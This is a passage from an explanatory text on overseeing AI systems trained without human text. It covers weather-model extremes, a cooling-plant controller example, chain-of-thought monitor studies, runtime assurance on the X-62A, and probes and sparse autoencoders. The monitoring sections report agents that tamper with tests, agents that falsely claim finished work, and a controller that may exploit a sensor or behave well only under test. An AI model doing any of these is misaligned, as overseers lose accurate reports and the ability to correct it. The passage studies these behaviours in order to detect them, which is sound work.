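| HRES (physics-based) | 47 | 65 | 62 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 50 | 91 | 68 |
| Aurora | 73 | 29 | 90 | 36 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 50 | 96 | 76 |

HRES missed fewer records than any of the learned models, but about two thirds of its heat warnings were false. Aurora's warnings were much more reliable, but it gave few of them. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record was broken, HRES generally scored best. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, weighting them three times as heavily as misses of the same size, HRES did considerably worse than every learned model at longer lead times. After a statistical correction for each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes, the forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, although Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.

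Engineers at a cooling plant would have to make the same choice before ranking two models. If missing an overheating compressor is far worse than making a needless inspection, they may prefer a model that raises many false alarms.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible futures, so they can show a small chance of an extreme without shifting the average much. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on heat records in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records lay above every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the learned model WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's range to 9% to 16%, but the learned models still did better on scores that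 assess the full forecast.

The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard estimates of the weather in 2022, both produced by ECMWF, contain about 623,000 and 796,000 cases of record heat, but only about 317,000 cases appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used the estimate on which the learned models had been fine-tuned, those models clearly beat the physics-based ensemble. With the other estimate, they no longer led on some measures. They led again at 5,778 weather stations, but 50% to 52% of the station records were still above everything they had forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

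In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) looked at events far past the old records, measuring each margin in units of the normal year-to-year variation in local extremes. Only 28 cases of heat in all of 2022 passed the record by two units or more, and some of those probably belonged to the same heatwave.

For forecasts two days ahead, the four learned ensembles scored 55% to 62% better than the physics-based one on heat beyond this threshold. Most of the gain came from cases in which the extreme heat did not occur. The physics-based ensemble forecast such heat more than eight times as often as it happened, and the learned models raised far fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases in which the heat did occur, WeatherNext 2 was about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble, although the forecaster's dilemma makes that comparison unfair to it. For extreme cold, however,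 WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the physics-based ensemble's error on the 203 cases that occurred.

These studies show that learned models can sometimes forecast beyond their records, but little of the evidence remains once ordinary days are removed. Training on similar events seems to help. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares forecasts across 178 tropical cyclones. Two learned models in operational use outperformed ECMWF's ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. Their training data presumably included strong cyclones.

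A global weather model can also learn about an unprecedented event in one place from similar events elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. The cooling-plant model has only one plant's logs to learn from. If that plant's compressor has never run on a 45-degree day, the model can't learn what happens then from any other part of its training data, and ten years of accurate forecasts on mild days don't make up for the missing data.

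### Two predicted hours at the cooling plant

A forecast can also help before anyone knows whether it is right. Suppose the controller proposes to close the bypass valve halfway. The engineers can give the forecasting model the plant's recent history twice, once with the valve fully open and once with it half closed, and have it generate 60 snapshots each time. The table below shows five invented readings from the last snapshot of each rollout.

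| Predicted after one hour | Valve fully open | Valve half closed |
|---|---|---|
| Water pumped (kg per second) | 20 | 15 |
| Water leaving the chiller (°C) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Water returning from the building, channel 37 (°C) | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Compressor power (kW) | 100 | 100 |
| Heat released outdoors (kW) | 520 | 520 |

Suppose the returning water is allowed to reach at most 13 degrees. Both rollouts stay below that, and the pumps move a quarter less water with the valve half closed, so that setting gets the higher reward. An engineer can check the limits from the table, and she can also check whether the numbers are physically possible.

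Energy doesn't disappear, so once the temperatures have settled, the heat that the chiller takes from the water plus the compressor's power should equal the heat released outdoors. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules. With the valve open, the chiller removes

20 × 4.2 × (12.0 − 7.0) = 420 kW,

and adding the compressor's 100 kW gives 520 kW, which matches the last row. With the valve half closed, it removes

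15 × 4.2 × (11.0 − 7.0) = 252 kW,

and the total is only 352 kW. The other 168 kW is missing. For the energy to balance, the returning water would have to be at about 13.7 degrees, which is above the limit. Either the forecast is wrong, or it correctly predicts what a badly placed thermometer will show. The engineer doesn't need to know which it is to keep the valve open until somebody has looked at the pipe.

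Unlike the command alone, this check gives her something to read before the valve moves. It works because she can identify the channels and the plant measures heat at a second location. It would not catch a forecast that is wrong but physically possible.

A model trained on logs may also wrongly predict what a valve setting would cause, because it has learned what usually followed that setting. If engineers closed the valve only on mild nights, a half-closed valve will coincide with low temperatures in the logs, and the rollout may predict cool water because of the weather. The log doesn't record why anyone closed the valve, so the model has no direct way to separate the valve's effect from the weather's. To separate them, the engineers could change the valve setting at random times within safe limits and add the results to the data.

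### Planning states that nobody can display

If a planner chooses its settings by comparing rollouts like these, the table also gives part of the explanation for its choice. The planner selects the half-closed valve because that forecast has the higher score, which an engineer can recalculate from the predicted flow and temperatures. She can then trace how the prediction led to the choice, although she still can't tell why the model predicts 11 degrees.

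MuZero, a program that DeepMind built to play board games and Atari video games, plans in a different way. It turns the current position into a list of numbers, s₀. For each move a that it considers, a learned function g produces the next list and a predicted reward:

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).

A second function estimates from sₖ how well the game is likely to go and which moves look promising. Training adjusts the functions so that the predicted rewards, values and moves match what happened in play or what the search recommended. It doesn't require that anyone can recover the board from sₖ, so the program can drop details of the position that don't affect its score and encode the rest in any way that works.

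A cooling-plant controller built like MuZero could also compare two valve settings an hour ahead. For each setting, the engineers would have a predicted score and 60 lists of numbers with no channel names, so they could not check the returning water against its limit or add up the heat. If the reward formula ignored the temperature of a pump bearing, the planning states might not include it, while the forecaster's snapshots would show a bearing that was about to overheat. Developers can avoid this by requiring a planner to predict the readings themselves, although that may reduce performance because the model then has to use part of its capacity on details that don't affect the score.

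### Monitors that see only actions

Many systems offer neither a forecast nor a chain of thought, so a monitor can use only their behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measured how much a monitor loses in this situation. The test suite has 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total (OpenAI, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2025), designed so that researchers would know, or could estimate, the right answer without reading the chain of thought.

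Some of the tests change one thing in the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. For example, a multiple-choice question might include a hint that a Stanford professor chose D. Other tests use mathematics and physics problems that people can solve in only a few known ways. When the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one of those methods in what the model wrote. Still others use tasks where the result reveals the misbehaviour. If an impossible coding task passes its tests, the agent must have tampered with something.

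In the tests with hints, a model may choose D without any help. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or 71%. Nobody can tell which 60 they are, so Guan and colleagues give a monitor the full sensitivity score if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint.

The overall score is generally

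true positive rate × true negative rate,

where the true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Unlike plain accuracy, this score doesn't change merely because one model misbehaves more often than another.

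The main monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, was given the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. Monitors given only the actions and final answer got middling scores overall and low scores on the tests without tools. Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better, and those given everything generally did best. Extra reasoning time also improved the monitor's score more when it could read the chain of thought.

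There were exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least readable chain of thought of the models tested, but its actions and answers were relatively easy to monitor. Some agents whose tools had failed falsely claimed to have finished the job, and their chains of thought showed no sign of the lie, probably because such a lie takes little reasoning. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at reading other OpenAI models than those from other companies.

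*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors of looped models also did much worse when they saw only actions, and it offers a possible explanation for part of the gap. In several selected examples, more loops made the final answer shorter, and it no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced it, although the chain of thought still did. These examples don't show how common the pattern is.

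### Why the gap may be different at a cooling plant

Guan and colleagues treat action-only monitoring as a baseline for how much oversight would remain if models stopped reasoning in text. This is useful for language models, but the gap between monitoring actions alone and monitoring reasoning as well could be larger or smaller in a system trained on sensor data.

It could be larger because a language model's actions still give the monitor a lot of language to read, such as final answers, code with meaningful names, and messages from tools, whereas a valve position contains none.

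It could be smaller because a cooling plant is much simpler to watch than an agent working on a large code repository. The plant has a limited number of valves, and physics restricts what they can do. An engineer can recalculate an energy balance, but no similar equation shows whether a professor's hint influenced an agent. The controller has also never learned from human text how to make an answer look innocent.

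The design of the tests may be more useful at the plant than their scores. Engineers could run a copy of the controller on data from the night it closed the bypass valve, then run it again with the preceding week's data replaced by data from a holiday week, when the building was empty. If the copy now leaves the valve open, the controller was probably preparing for the morning's demand. If the copy still closes it, that explanation looks weak, and the engineers have reason to suspect the thermometer.

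A test like this can separate two explanations without any verbal report from the controller, but somebody has to think of both explanations first. Testing every possible influence quickly becomes impractical. With 200 channels there are 19,900 pairs to alter, and testers must also choose which of the 4,096 minutes to change and by how much. Altered histories may also be so unlike real ones that the controller's response to them is poor evidence of how it responds to real ones.

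### What 3,000 hours without a failure can show

Suppose the controller has run the plant for 3,000 hours without a failure. If every hour had the same probability p of a failure, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record over n hours would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

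The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. For 3,000 hours, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 hours would be less than one in 20. That is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is lower.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the record is compatible with almost nine failures a year. To lower the bound to one a year, the engineers would need about 26,000 hours, or three years, without a failure.

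Even this modest result assumes that the hours are independent, which they aren't at a cooling plant, because a heatwave or a clogged filter affects many hours in a row. If conditions typically last a week, 3,000 hours amount to roughly 18 independent trials, and the bound on the chance of failure becomes 15% in any given week.

The calculation also assumes that the tested hours resemble the ones to come. Three thousand hours are 125 days, which could run from October to early February without a hot afternoon. If only 30 of the hours were extremely hot, the bound on the controller's failure rate in such hours is about 10%, however well it did in the other 2,970. Van Velthoven and colleagues had 28 cases of extreme heat from a year of weather over nearly all the world's land. Even if a model had forecast all 28 correctly and the cases were independent, its failure rate on such events could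 still have been 10%.

The bound also holds only if someone notices every failure. If the plant's alarms catch only half of them, the bound doubles to two failures in 1,000 hours. Retraining the controller restarts the count, because the new version has no record. If a planner had learned the engineers' test schedule, its clean record might show only how it behaves during tests.

### Limits that a controller cannot override

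With runtime assurance, oversight depends less on the test record. An independent program checks each command before it reaches the machine and replaces any that would take the machine out of a set of permitted states. The check doesn't depend on why the controller issued the command, so it works equally well whether the controller is a neural network, a person or a random number generator.

One common method uses a control barrier function, which measures the remaining margin of safety. Suppose the gas leaving the plant's compressor must stay below 95 degrees. If T is its current temperature, the margin is 95 − T, and the program can require that

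rate of rise ≤ k(95 − T).

With k set to 0.05 per minute, the gas may warm by at most 0.4 degrees a minute at 87 degrees and 0.05 degrees a minute at 94. At 95 degrees it is not allowed to warm at all. The margin below 95 degrees can shrink by no more than about 5% a minute, so it never reaches zero.

The program normally makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. Suppose the gas is at 87 degrees and the controller's command would open the valve to 50%, warming the gas by 0.6 degrees a minute. If opening the valve to 60% would keep the rise to 0.4 degrees a minute, the program sends 60% instead. For this it needs a working thermometer and a reliable estimate of how the valve affects the temperature. That estimate should come from a separate physical model, because otherwise the program could have the same errors as the learned controller.

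Some machines can't stop or slow down quickly, so the program also needs a backup manoeuvre, and it must act while the manoeuvre is still possible. If an aircraft flies at speed v and its maximum sideways acceleration is a, its tightest turn has a radius of v²/a. At 200 metres per second and 40 metres per second squared, the radius is 1,000 metres. If the aircraft is flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area, the program has to begin the turn at least a kilometre before the edge.

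### Runtime assurance on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter modified to test autonomous flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests on this aircraft of a runtime-assurance system called Guardrails, flown with the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. When the aircraft gets close to a limit, Guardrails smoothly blends the pilot's pitch and roll commands with those of a backup controller. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

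An AI pilot can fly the X-62A, but a human pilot flew it in these tests. The tests still provide some evidence about how Guardrails would work with an AI pilot, because it acts on commands and not on the reasoning behind them, and a test pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test. However, a neural network might produce rapid or strange sequences of commands that a person would not.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network controlled a detailed model of the X-62A, built from flight-test data. The simulated aircraft began on a course towards another aircraft, and the runtime-assurance system had to steer it away. The system succeeded after the researchers tuned its settings. They had designed it using a simpler model of flight, so the simulation also tested whether it would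 still work when the aircraft didn't behave exactly as that model predicted.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines what could go wrong in a planned flight test of a neural-network controller with the same two protections, collision avoidance and a geofence (a boundary the aircraft may not cross). The plan allowed flights only in daylight, in formations of two aircraft, and in scenarios the team had already prepared and simulated. A human pilot would fly the aircraft into and out of the test range. Some tests would also replace the neural network with a scripted controller so the team could check the protections separately. The software was therefore only one layer of safety, and many of the others depended on people keeping the test simple.

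Fourteen successes are few compared with the numbers in the previous calculation. If they had been independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 19%. Confidence in runtime assurance comes mainly from a mathematical guarantee that the system stays within its limits if the measurements and the model of the machine are accurate enough. The flight tests help show whether those conditions hold on a real aircraft.

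The guarantee covers only the written limits. A command to close a bypass valve halfway at 3 a.m. probably breaks none of them, so the program would allow it whether the controller was preparing for the morning or exploiting the thermometer.

### Harm outside the measured channels

Suppose a small server room at the far end of the building depends on the cooling plant, and none of the 200 channels measures its temperature. When the bypass valve is half closed, the room gets too little cold water and its machines slowly overheat.

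The forecaster's record stays perfect, because no later reading contradicts it. The two rollouts show nothing wrong with the room. The energy check doesn't help either, because the room gives off two kilowatts, less than half a percent of the 420 kilowatts in the balance, which is easily lost in measurement error. A monitor on the controller detects an ordinary valve command. The 3,000 hours count as free of failures, and the runtime-assurance program can't enforce a limit on a temperature it doesn't receive.

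Real tests have similar gaps. Van Velthoven and colleagues calculated their scores on a grid with cells up to about 170 kilometres across, at two times a day, so the scores miss local peaks and gusts of wind, which can do much of the damage in a storm. OpenAI acknowledges that each of its evaluations measures a single aspect of a model's reasoning and that many others remain untested.

The controller learned from 200 columns of numbers, none of which measured the server room. A language model running the same plant might mention the room in its chain of thought, because human writing describes things that no instrument in the building measures, including servers that overheat when the cooling fails. Engineers could put a thermometer in the room once they knew it was at risk.

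## Reading a model's internal activations without words

Engineers can't tell from the cooling plant's log whether the controller closed the bypass valve to prepare for the morning's demand or to exploit the badly placed thermometer. But the calculation behind the command would probably differ in the two cases, and engineers can record every activation in it.

Researchers use two main tools to analyze these activations. They train a probe to detect a property they have already named, and a sparse autoencoder to find recurring patterns, which they name afterward.

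### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether some property holds. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the usual form is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here w·h means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. With activations (2, −1, 3), weights (0.5, 1, 0.4) and b = −0.2, the total is 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. If engineers had trained this probe to detect a dirty condenser, this output would mean an estimated 73% chance that the condenser is dirty.

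Training a probe requires labelled examples. The engineers could take these from the maintenance book, which records the days when a technician found the condenser dirty or clean, and run the plant model on the readings from those days. They would then adjust w and b, but not the plant model, until the probe's output matched the labels.

A probe can look more accurate than it is. The plant model has 1,024 activations in each layer, so with only 200 labelled days a probe could almost certainly fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights in the probe and test it on examples they held back from training.

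A probe can also succeed because the property was obvious in the input. For example, a probe for the temperature of the returning water would do very well because channel 37 reports it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count something as learned only if no function of the input as simple as the probe would recover it.

### Sparse autoencoders

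A probe finds only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works on unlabelled activations and rewrites them as a sum,

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as h. The constant c is a list of the same length. Each f measures how strongly its direction is present in a given h. One common version keeps only the k largest values of f and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the directions to minimize the squared difference between h and the sum. Researchers call a direction, together with its strength, a feature.

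The method is motivated by a suspicion that networks store more properties than they have activations by using each activation to help represent several. A direction might then have a single meaning even though an individual activation would not. A sparse autoencoder with eight times as many directions as activations would give the plant model 8,192 features in one layer. With k set to 32, it would describe each snapshot using 32 of those features.

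Labels are needed only at the end, when someone has to interpret a feature such as feature 5,117. An engineer usually does this by collecting the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and looking for what they have in common. At five minutes per feature, one engineer would need about 683 hours, or 17 working weeks, to label one layer of the plant model.

### Naming a waveform

In a language model, the inputs that activate a feature most strongly are passages of text. If twenty of them discuss condensers, the reader can name the feature from what they say.

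In the plant model, the strongest examples are stretches of log up to 68 hours long, each with 200 curves. An engineer might notice that the flow falls in all of them and that channel 37 drops shortly afterwards. She could call the feature "the building needs less cooling", "low flow" or "the thermometer is reading low", and each name would fit every example. Two of these names match the two explanations for the valve command, so the feature is as ambiguous as the command.

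Collecting more examples from the same log wouldn't help. The engineer needs a measurement that the log doesn't contain, such as readings from a second thermometer held against the pipe on a dozen nights. She could also use those readings as labels for a probe. Besides helping her interpret the activations, the labels would add information about the plant that the model's training data lacked.

### Looking for physics inside Walrus

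Physical theory can supply names too. *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) tries this on Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that predicts how fluids and similar materials move. Polymathic AI trained Walrus on nineteen kinds of physical scenario, mostly from numerical simulations.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald chose a simple case from the training data, a shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and curl up into vortices. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 2,816 activations in the middle of the network, which gave them 22,528 features. To decide which to examine, they used enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling:

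E = ∫ |ω|² dx,

where ω is the vorticity, or local spin, and the integral covers the whole flow. For each feature, they added up its strength across the flow at every time step and calculated how closely the total rose and fell with enstrophy.

The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together. When the researchers shuffled the enstrophy values in time, 99% of the correlations were below 0.30. Without shuffling, about 10% of features exceeded 0.30 (one caption gives 6%), which leaves between 1,350 and 2,250 candidates. The threshold was probably too easy to pass, because enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation and any feature that also drifts gradually may correlate with it. Shuffling removes that gradual change, so the shuffled correlations don't account for this effect.

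Rosenfeld and Sonnewald then mapped where the leading features were active. At time step 15, the same ten features were active in very similar regions of two simulations with different viscosities. The similarity didn't last into the later snapshots, and a third simulation showed little pattern. Features that the researchers expected to respond to similarly shaped vortices did not do so consistently.

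Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not explain why. Walrus may represent the flow in a way that doesn't match the quantities physicists use, one layer may give too narrow a view, or the sparse autoencoder or the ranking may have introduced artifacts. They also could not establish how the features relate to Walrus's errors, such as an excess of fine structure in its predictions that is invisible to the eye. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) had earlier reported interpretable physical features in a weather model, so the difficulty may not be general. But the engineers at the cooling plant lack the equations of the flow and its exact state at every point, both of which Rosenfeld and Sonnewald had.

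### How well people understand image features

Almost anyone can recognise what is in a photograph, so vision models should be an easier case. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) tested how well people understand the features of six vision transformers, using about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image made to activate it. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In another, they described the feature in words.

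The table gives the scores for the clicking task, on which random clicks would score about 50 and perfect ones 100.

| Model | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Photographs with category labels | 86 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Photographs with category labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 |

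The four newer, general-purpose models all scored below ViT-B, the older model of the same size. Colin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between these scores and the models' performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping parts of an object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with six models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.81 to be significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The results still give developers a reason not to expect a more capable model to be easier to read.

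Including text in the training data made no obvious difference to how easy a model's features were to understand. CLIP scored about the same as DINOv3, and SigLIP about the same as DINOv2. The two highest-scoring models were trained on categories that people chose, and across the six models, features were easier to understand when a model's measure of broad similarity matched people's judgments. A model trained on plant logs has neither captions nor human-chosen categories to learn from.

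The best predictor of a high score was how concentrated a feature's activity was in one part of the image. A plant feature involving three channels for ten minutes would presumably also be easier to understand than one spread over 200 channels and two days. Developers may be able to encourage local features, since DINOv3's training explicitly promotes them.

Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score. So an engineer's confidence in the name she gives a waveform is weak evidence that the name is right. A better test would be to ask her to predict when the feature will be active in a stretch of log she hasn't seen.

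### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can read the internal activations of a model trained without human text comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how play might continue.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Many of the labels came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose evaluation has named parts such as king safety and mobility. The researchers also wrote code to label another 116 concepts. Because a computer could label any position this way, they could train each probe on about 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games.

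For concepts with a numerical value, the researchers left out σ and measured success by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value, ĉ is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average. Perfect estimates give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² was above 0.75 after ten of the network's twenty layers, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Other probes could detect a threat of checkmate.

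McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the raw board. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board, which suggests that the network had computed them. The results for other concepts stayed close to zero throughout, and a disproportionate number of these concepts involved pawns.

The researchers also examined the twelve most extreme errors in which the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did. In every one, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account.

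These probes could find only concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study they published in final form in 2025, looked for concepts that people lacked. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rated lower. For each comparison, they looked for a direction v with as few large entries as possible that satisfied

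v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ are the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those along a rejected one. Nobody had to label anything, because AlphaZero's choices provided the contrast. A plant controller that compared rollouts would provide a similar one.

Most of the directions were not useful, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. They first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions typical of a concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only directions that fitted activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

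Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions built around the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the queenside.

The grandmasters learned these ideas from board positions, without any verbal explanation from AlphaZero. So experts might be able to learn what a model trained without human text has found, even if the model can't put it into words. But chess is close to an ideal case. Any player can read the board, Stockfish can label positions automatically, and the four grandmasters were among the best players in the world. They also learned to anticipate AlphaZero's choices, but not necessarily everything that went into them.

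### Changing activations to test what they do

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information. It doesn't show that the model uses it, a limitation that McGrath and colleagues acknowledge in their own results. To find out, researchers can change the activations while the model is running,

h′ = h + βv,

where v is the direction under test and β sets the strength of the change. If the model uses what v represents, its output should change to match.

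Schut and colleagues amplified a concept's direction in AlphaZero's network, and its moves then fitted the concept more closely. A direction that people had found by analysis therefore influenced play as they expected, which is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy. In 2025, Fear and colleagues ran a similar test on Walrus and reported causal control over physical concepts.

Reading and control don't always go together. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 3 million parameters from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine some of six given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model might first try 6 × 75 = 450, then abandon that attempt and calculate 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. The training examples were search records from a version of A*, the algorithm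 used in the maze experiments.

Probes could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be right. By the end of a record they reached an AUROC of about 0.94, which means they scored a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is less impressive because the model has written out most of its solution by then, but the probes were already clearly better than chance early in the record.

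Nwadike and colleagues then pushed the activations in the "correct" direction and had the model solve 256 problems again. They tried directions from three sources:

- The weights of the probes, applied to all 22 attention heads (the parts of a transformer that draw on earlier tokens), corrected 3 answers and spoiled 7.
- The difference between the average activations in successful and failed attempts corrected at most 5 answers and spoiled 4.
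- A direction that the researchers had optimised to make correct answers more likely corrected at most 5 and spoiled 3.

Steering at more points changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The model's activations showed whether it was heading toward a correct answer, but steering along these directions did not reliably produce one.

A monitor doesn't need to steer a model, so a probe that only reads its activations can still be useful. But the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. For example, if every known case in which the controller exploited the thermometer happened at night, a probe could score perfectly by detecting darkness and then miss the first case that happened at noon.

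### Whether capable models converge

Reading a sensor-trained model would be easier if its activations resembled those of a model that people already understand. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that deep networks increasingly represent the world in similar ways. As vision models and language models get larger, they become more similar in which things they represent as alike. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

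*The Platonic Universe* (2025), which tests the idea on astronomical data, lists three proposed reasons why different models' representations might converge. Training on more varied tasks forces a model to capture more of the underlying reality, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks favour simple solutions. None of these requires human text. If these effects were strong enough, engineers could match the plant model's activations to those of a language model and use the language model's words to describe them.

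Researchers often measure the similarity by comparing neighbours. For each object, they list the k objects with the most similar activations in each of two representations, A and B, and calculate

overlap = (number of objects on both lists) / k,

which they average over all the objects. If four of a galaxy's ten nearest neighbours in A are also among its ten nearest in B, the overlap is 0.4. For unrelated representations of 1,000 galaxies, it would be about 0.01.

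Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, used 36 pretrained models and pairs of observations of the same objects. Each pair matched an image from the Subaru Telescope's Hyper Suprime-Cam with a spectrum or an image from a different survey. In all 139 comparisons, the neighbours agreed significantly more than chance at some layer. Larger models did not agree more strongly, which counts against the hypothesis that scale drives convergence, at least for these data.

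The researchers then tested whether the shared structure carried physical information in the same form. They trained linear predictors of redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that astronomers use to estimate its distance, each on one model's activations for one survey. The predictors had an average R² (the same measure as r² above) of 0.503 on new galaxies from the same survey. Every predictor scored below zero on activations for the other survey. The median was −1.43, which means the squared error was about 2.4 times that of always guessing the average redshift.

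Both results can be true because two sets of activations can place the same galaxies close together and still require different weights to predict redshift. Similarly, rotating a city map by a quarter turn leaves every building with the same neighbours, but the rule "further right means further east" no longer works.

Duraphe and colleagues' test was strict because they allowed no adjustment for the second survey. They note that other researchers have improved transfer between surveys by adapting their models. This is like using the known positions of a few buildings to turn the rotated map back.

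Smith and Sourav (2026) provide more favourable evidence in *Gestalt*. They combined the galaxy representations of 22 existing models, and the combination beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of how well it predicted galaxies' physical properties and shapes. They interpret each model as a noisy view of a common structure. But performance also rose with the variety of architectures in the mix, which suggests that the models had captured partly different information, since combining them would have added little if they had fully converged.

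A more basic obstacle for the cooling plant is that nobody has written a sentence to go with each snapshot of it. Huh and colleagues compare models of images and text, and people took most of those photographs and wrote those sentences. Comparing neighbours also requires pairs, such as a photograph and its caption or two images of one galaxy. Without pairs of snapshots and sentences, engineers could neither measure convergence with a language model nor use it. Anyone training a translator from activations to sentences faces the same shortage.

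### Shared physics and different goals

Even if networks converged completely on the same physical concepts, those concepts wouldn't reveal a controller's goal. Li and colleagues define a world model as a simplified description of the world's state that a simple function can recover from a network's activations, such as a floor plan of the living room in a robot vacuum cleaner's network. They deliberately leave the effects of actions out of the definition. Two vacuum cleaners could therefore contain the same floor plan while one cleans every corner and the other avoids the carpet.

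Similarly, suppose two valve controllers have identical activations h in every situation. One closes the bypass valve whenever u·h is positive, and the other whenever it is negative. They always do the opposite of each other, but a probe for water temperature works equally well on both.

The argument for convergence is that every model that predicts how water carries heat has to fit the same physics, so the models may end up with similar concepts of flow and temperature. But physics doesn't determine whether a controller aims for a comfortable building or just a low thermometer reading. A controller's goals come from its reward and training, which differ between systems.

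Activations may still contain evidence about goals. McGrath and colleagues used human chess concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of how a game would end. Early in training, that estimate depended mainly on the pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important later. The researchers already knew that training rewarded winning, so the analysis showed what AlphaZero treated as signs of a win. Engineers could similarly test whether the cooling-plant controller's expected score depends on the water's true temperature or on the reading in channel 37. They couldn't separate the two using the archived logs, which contain only the reading.

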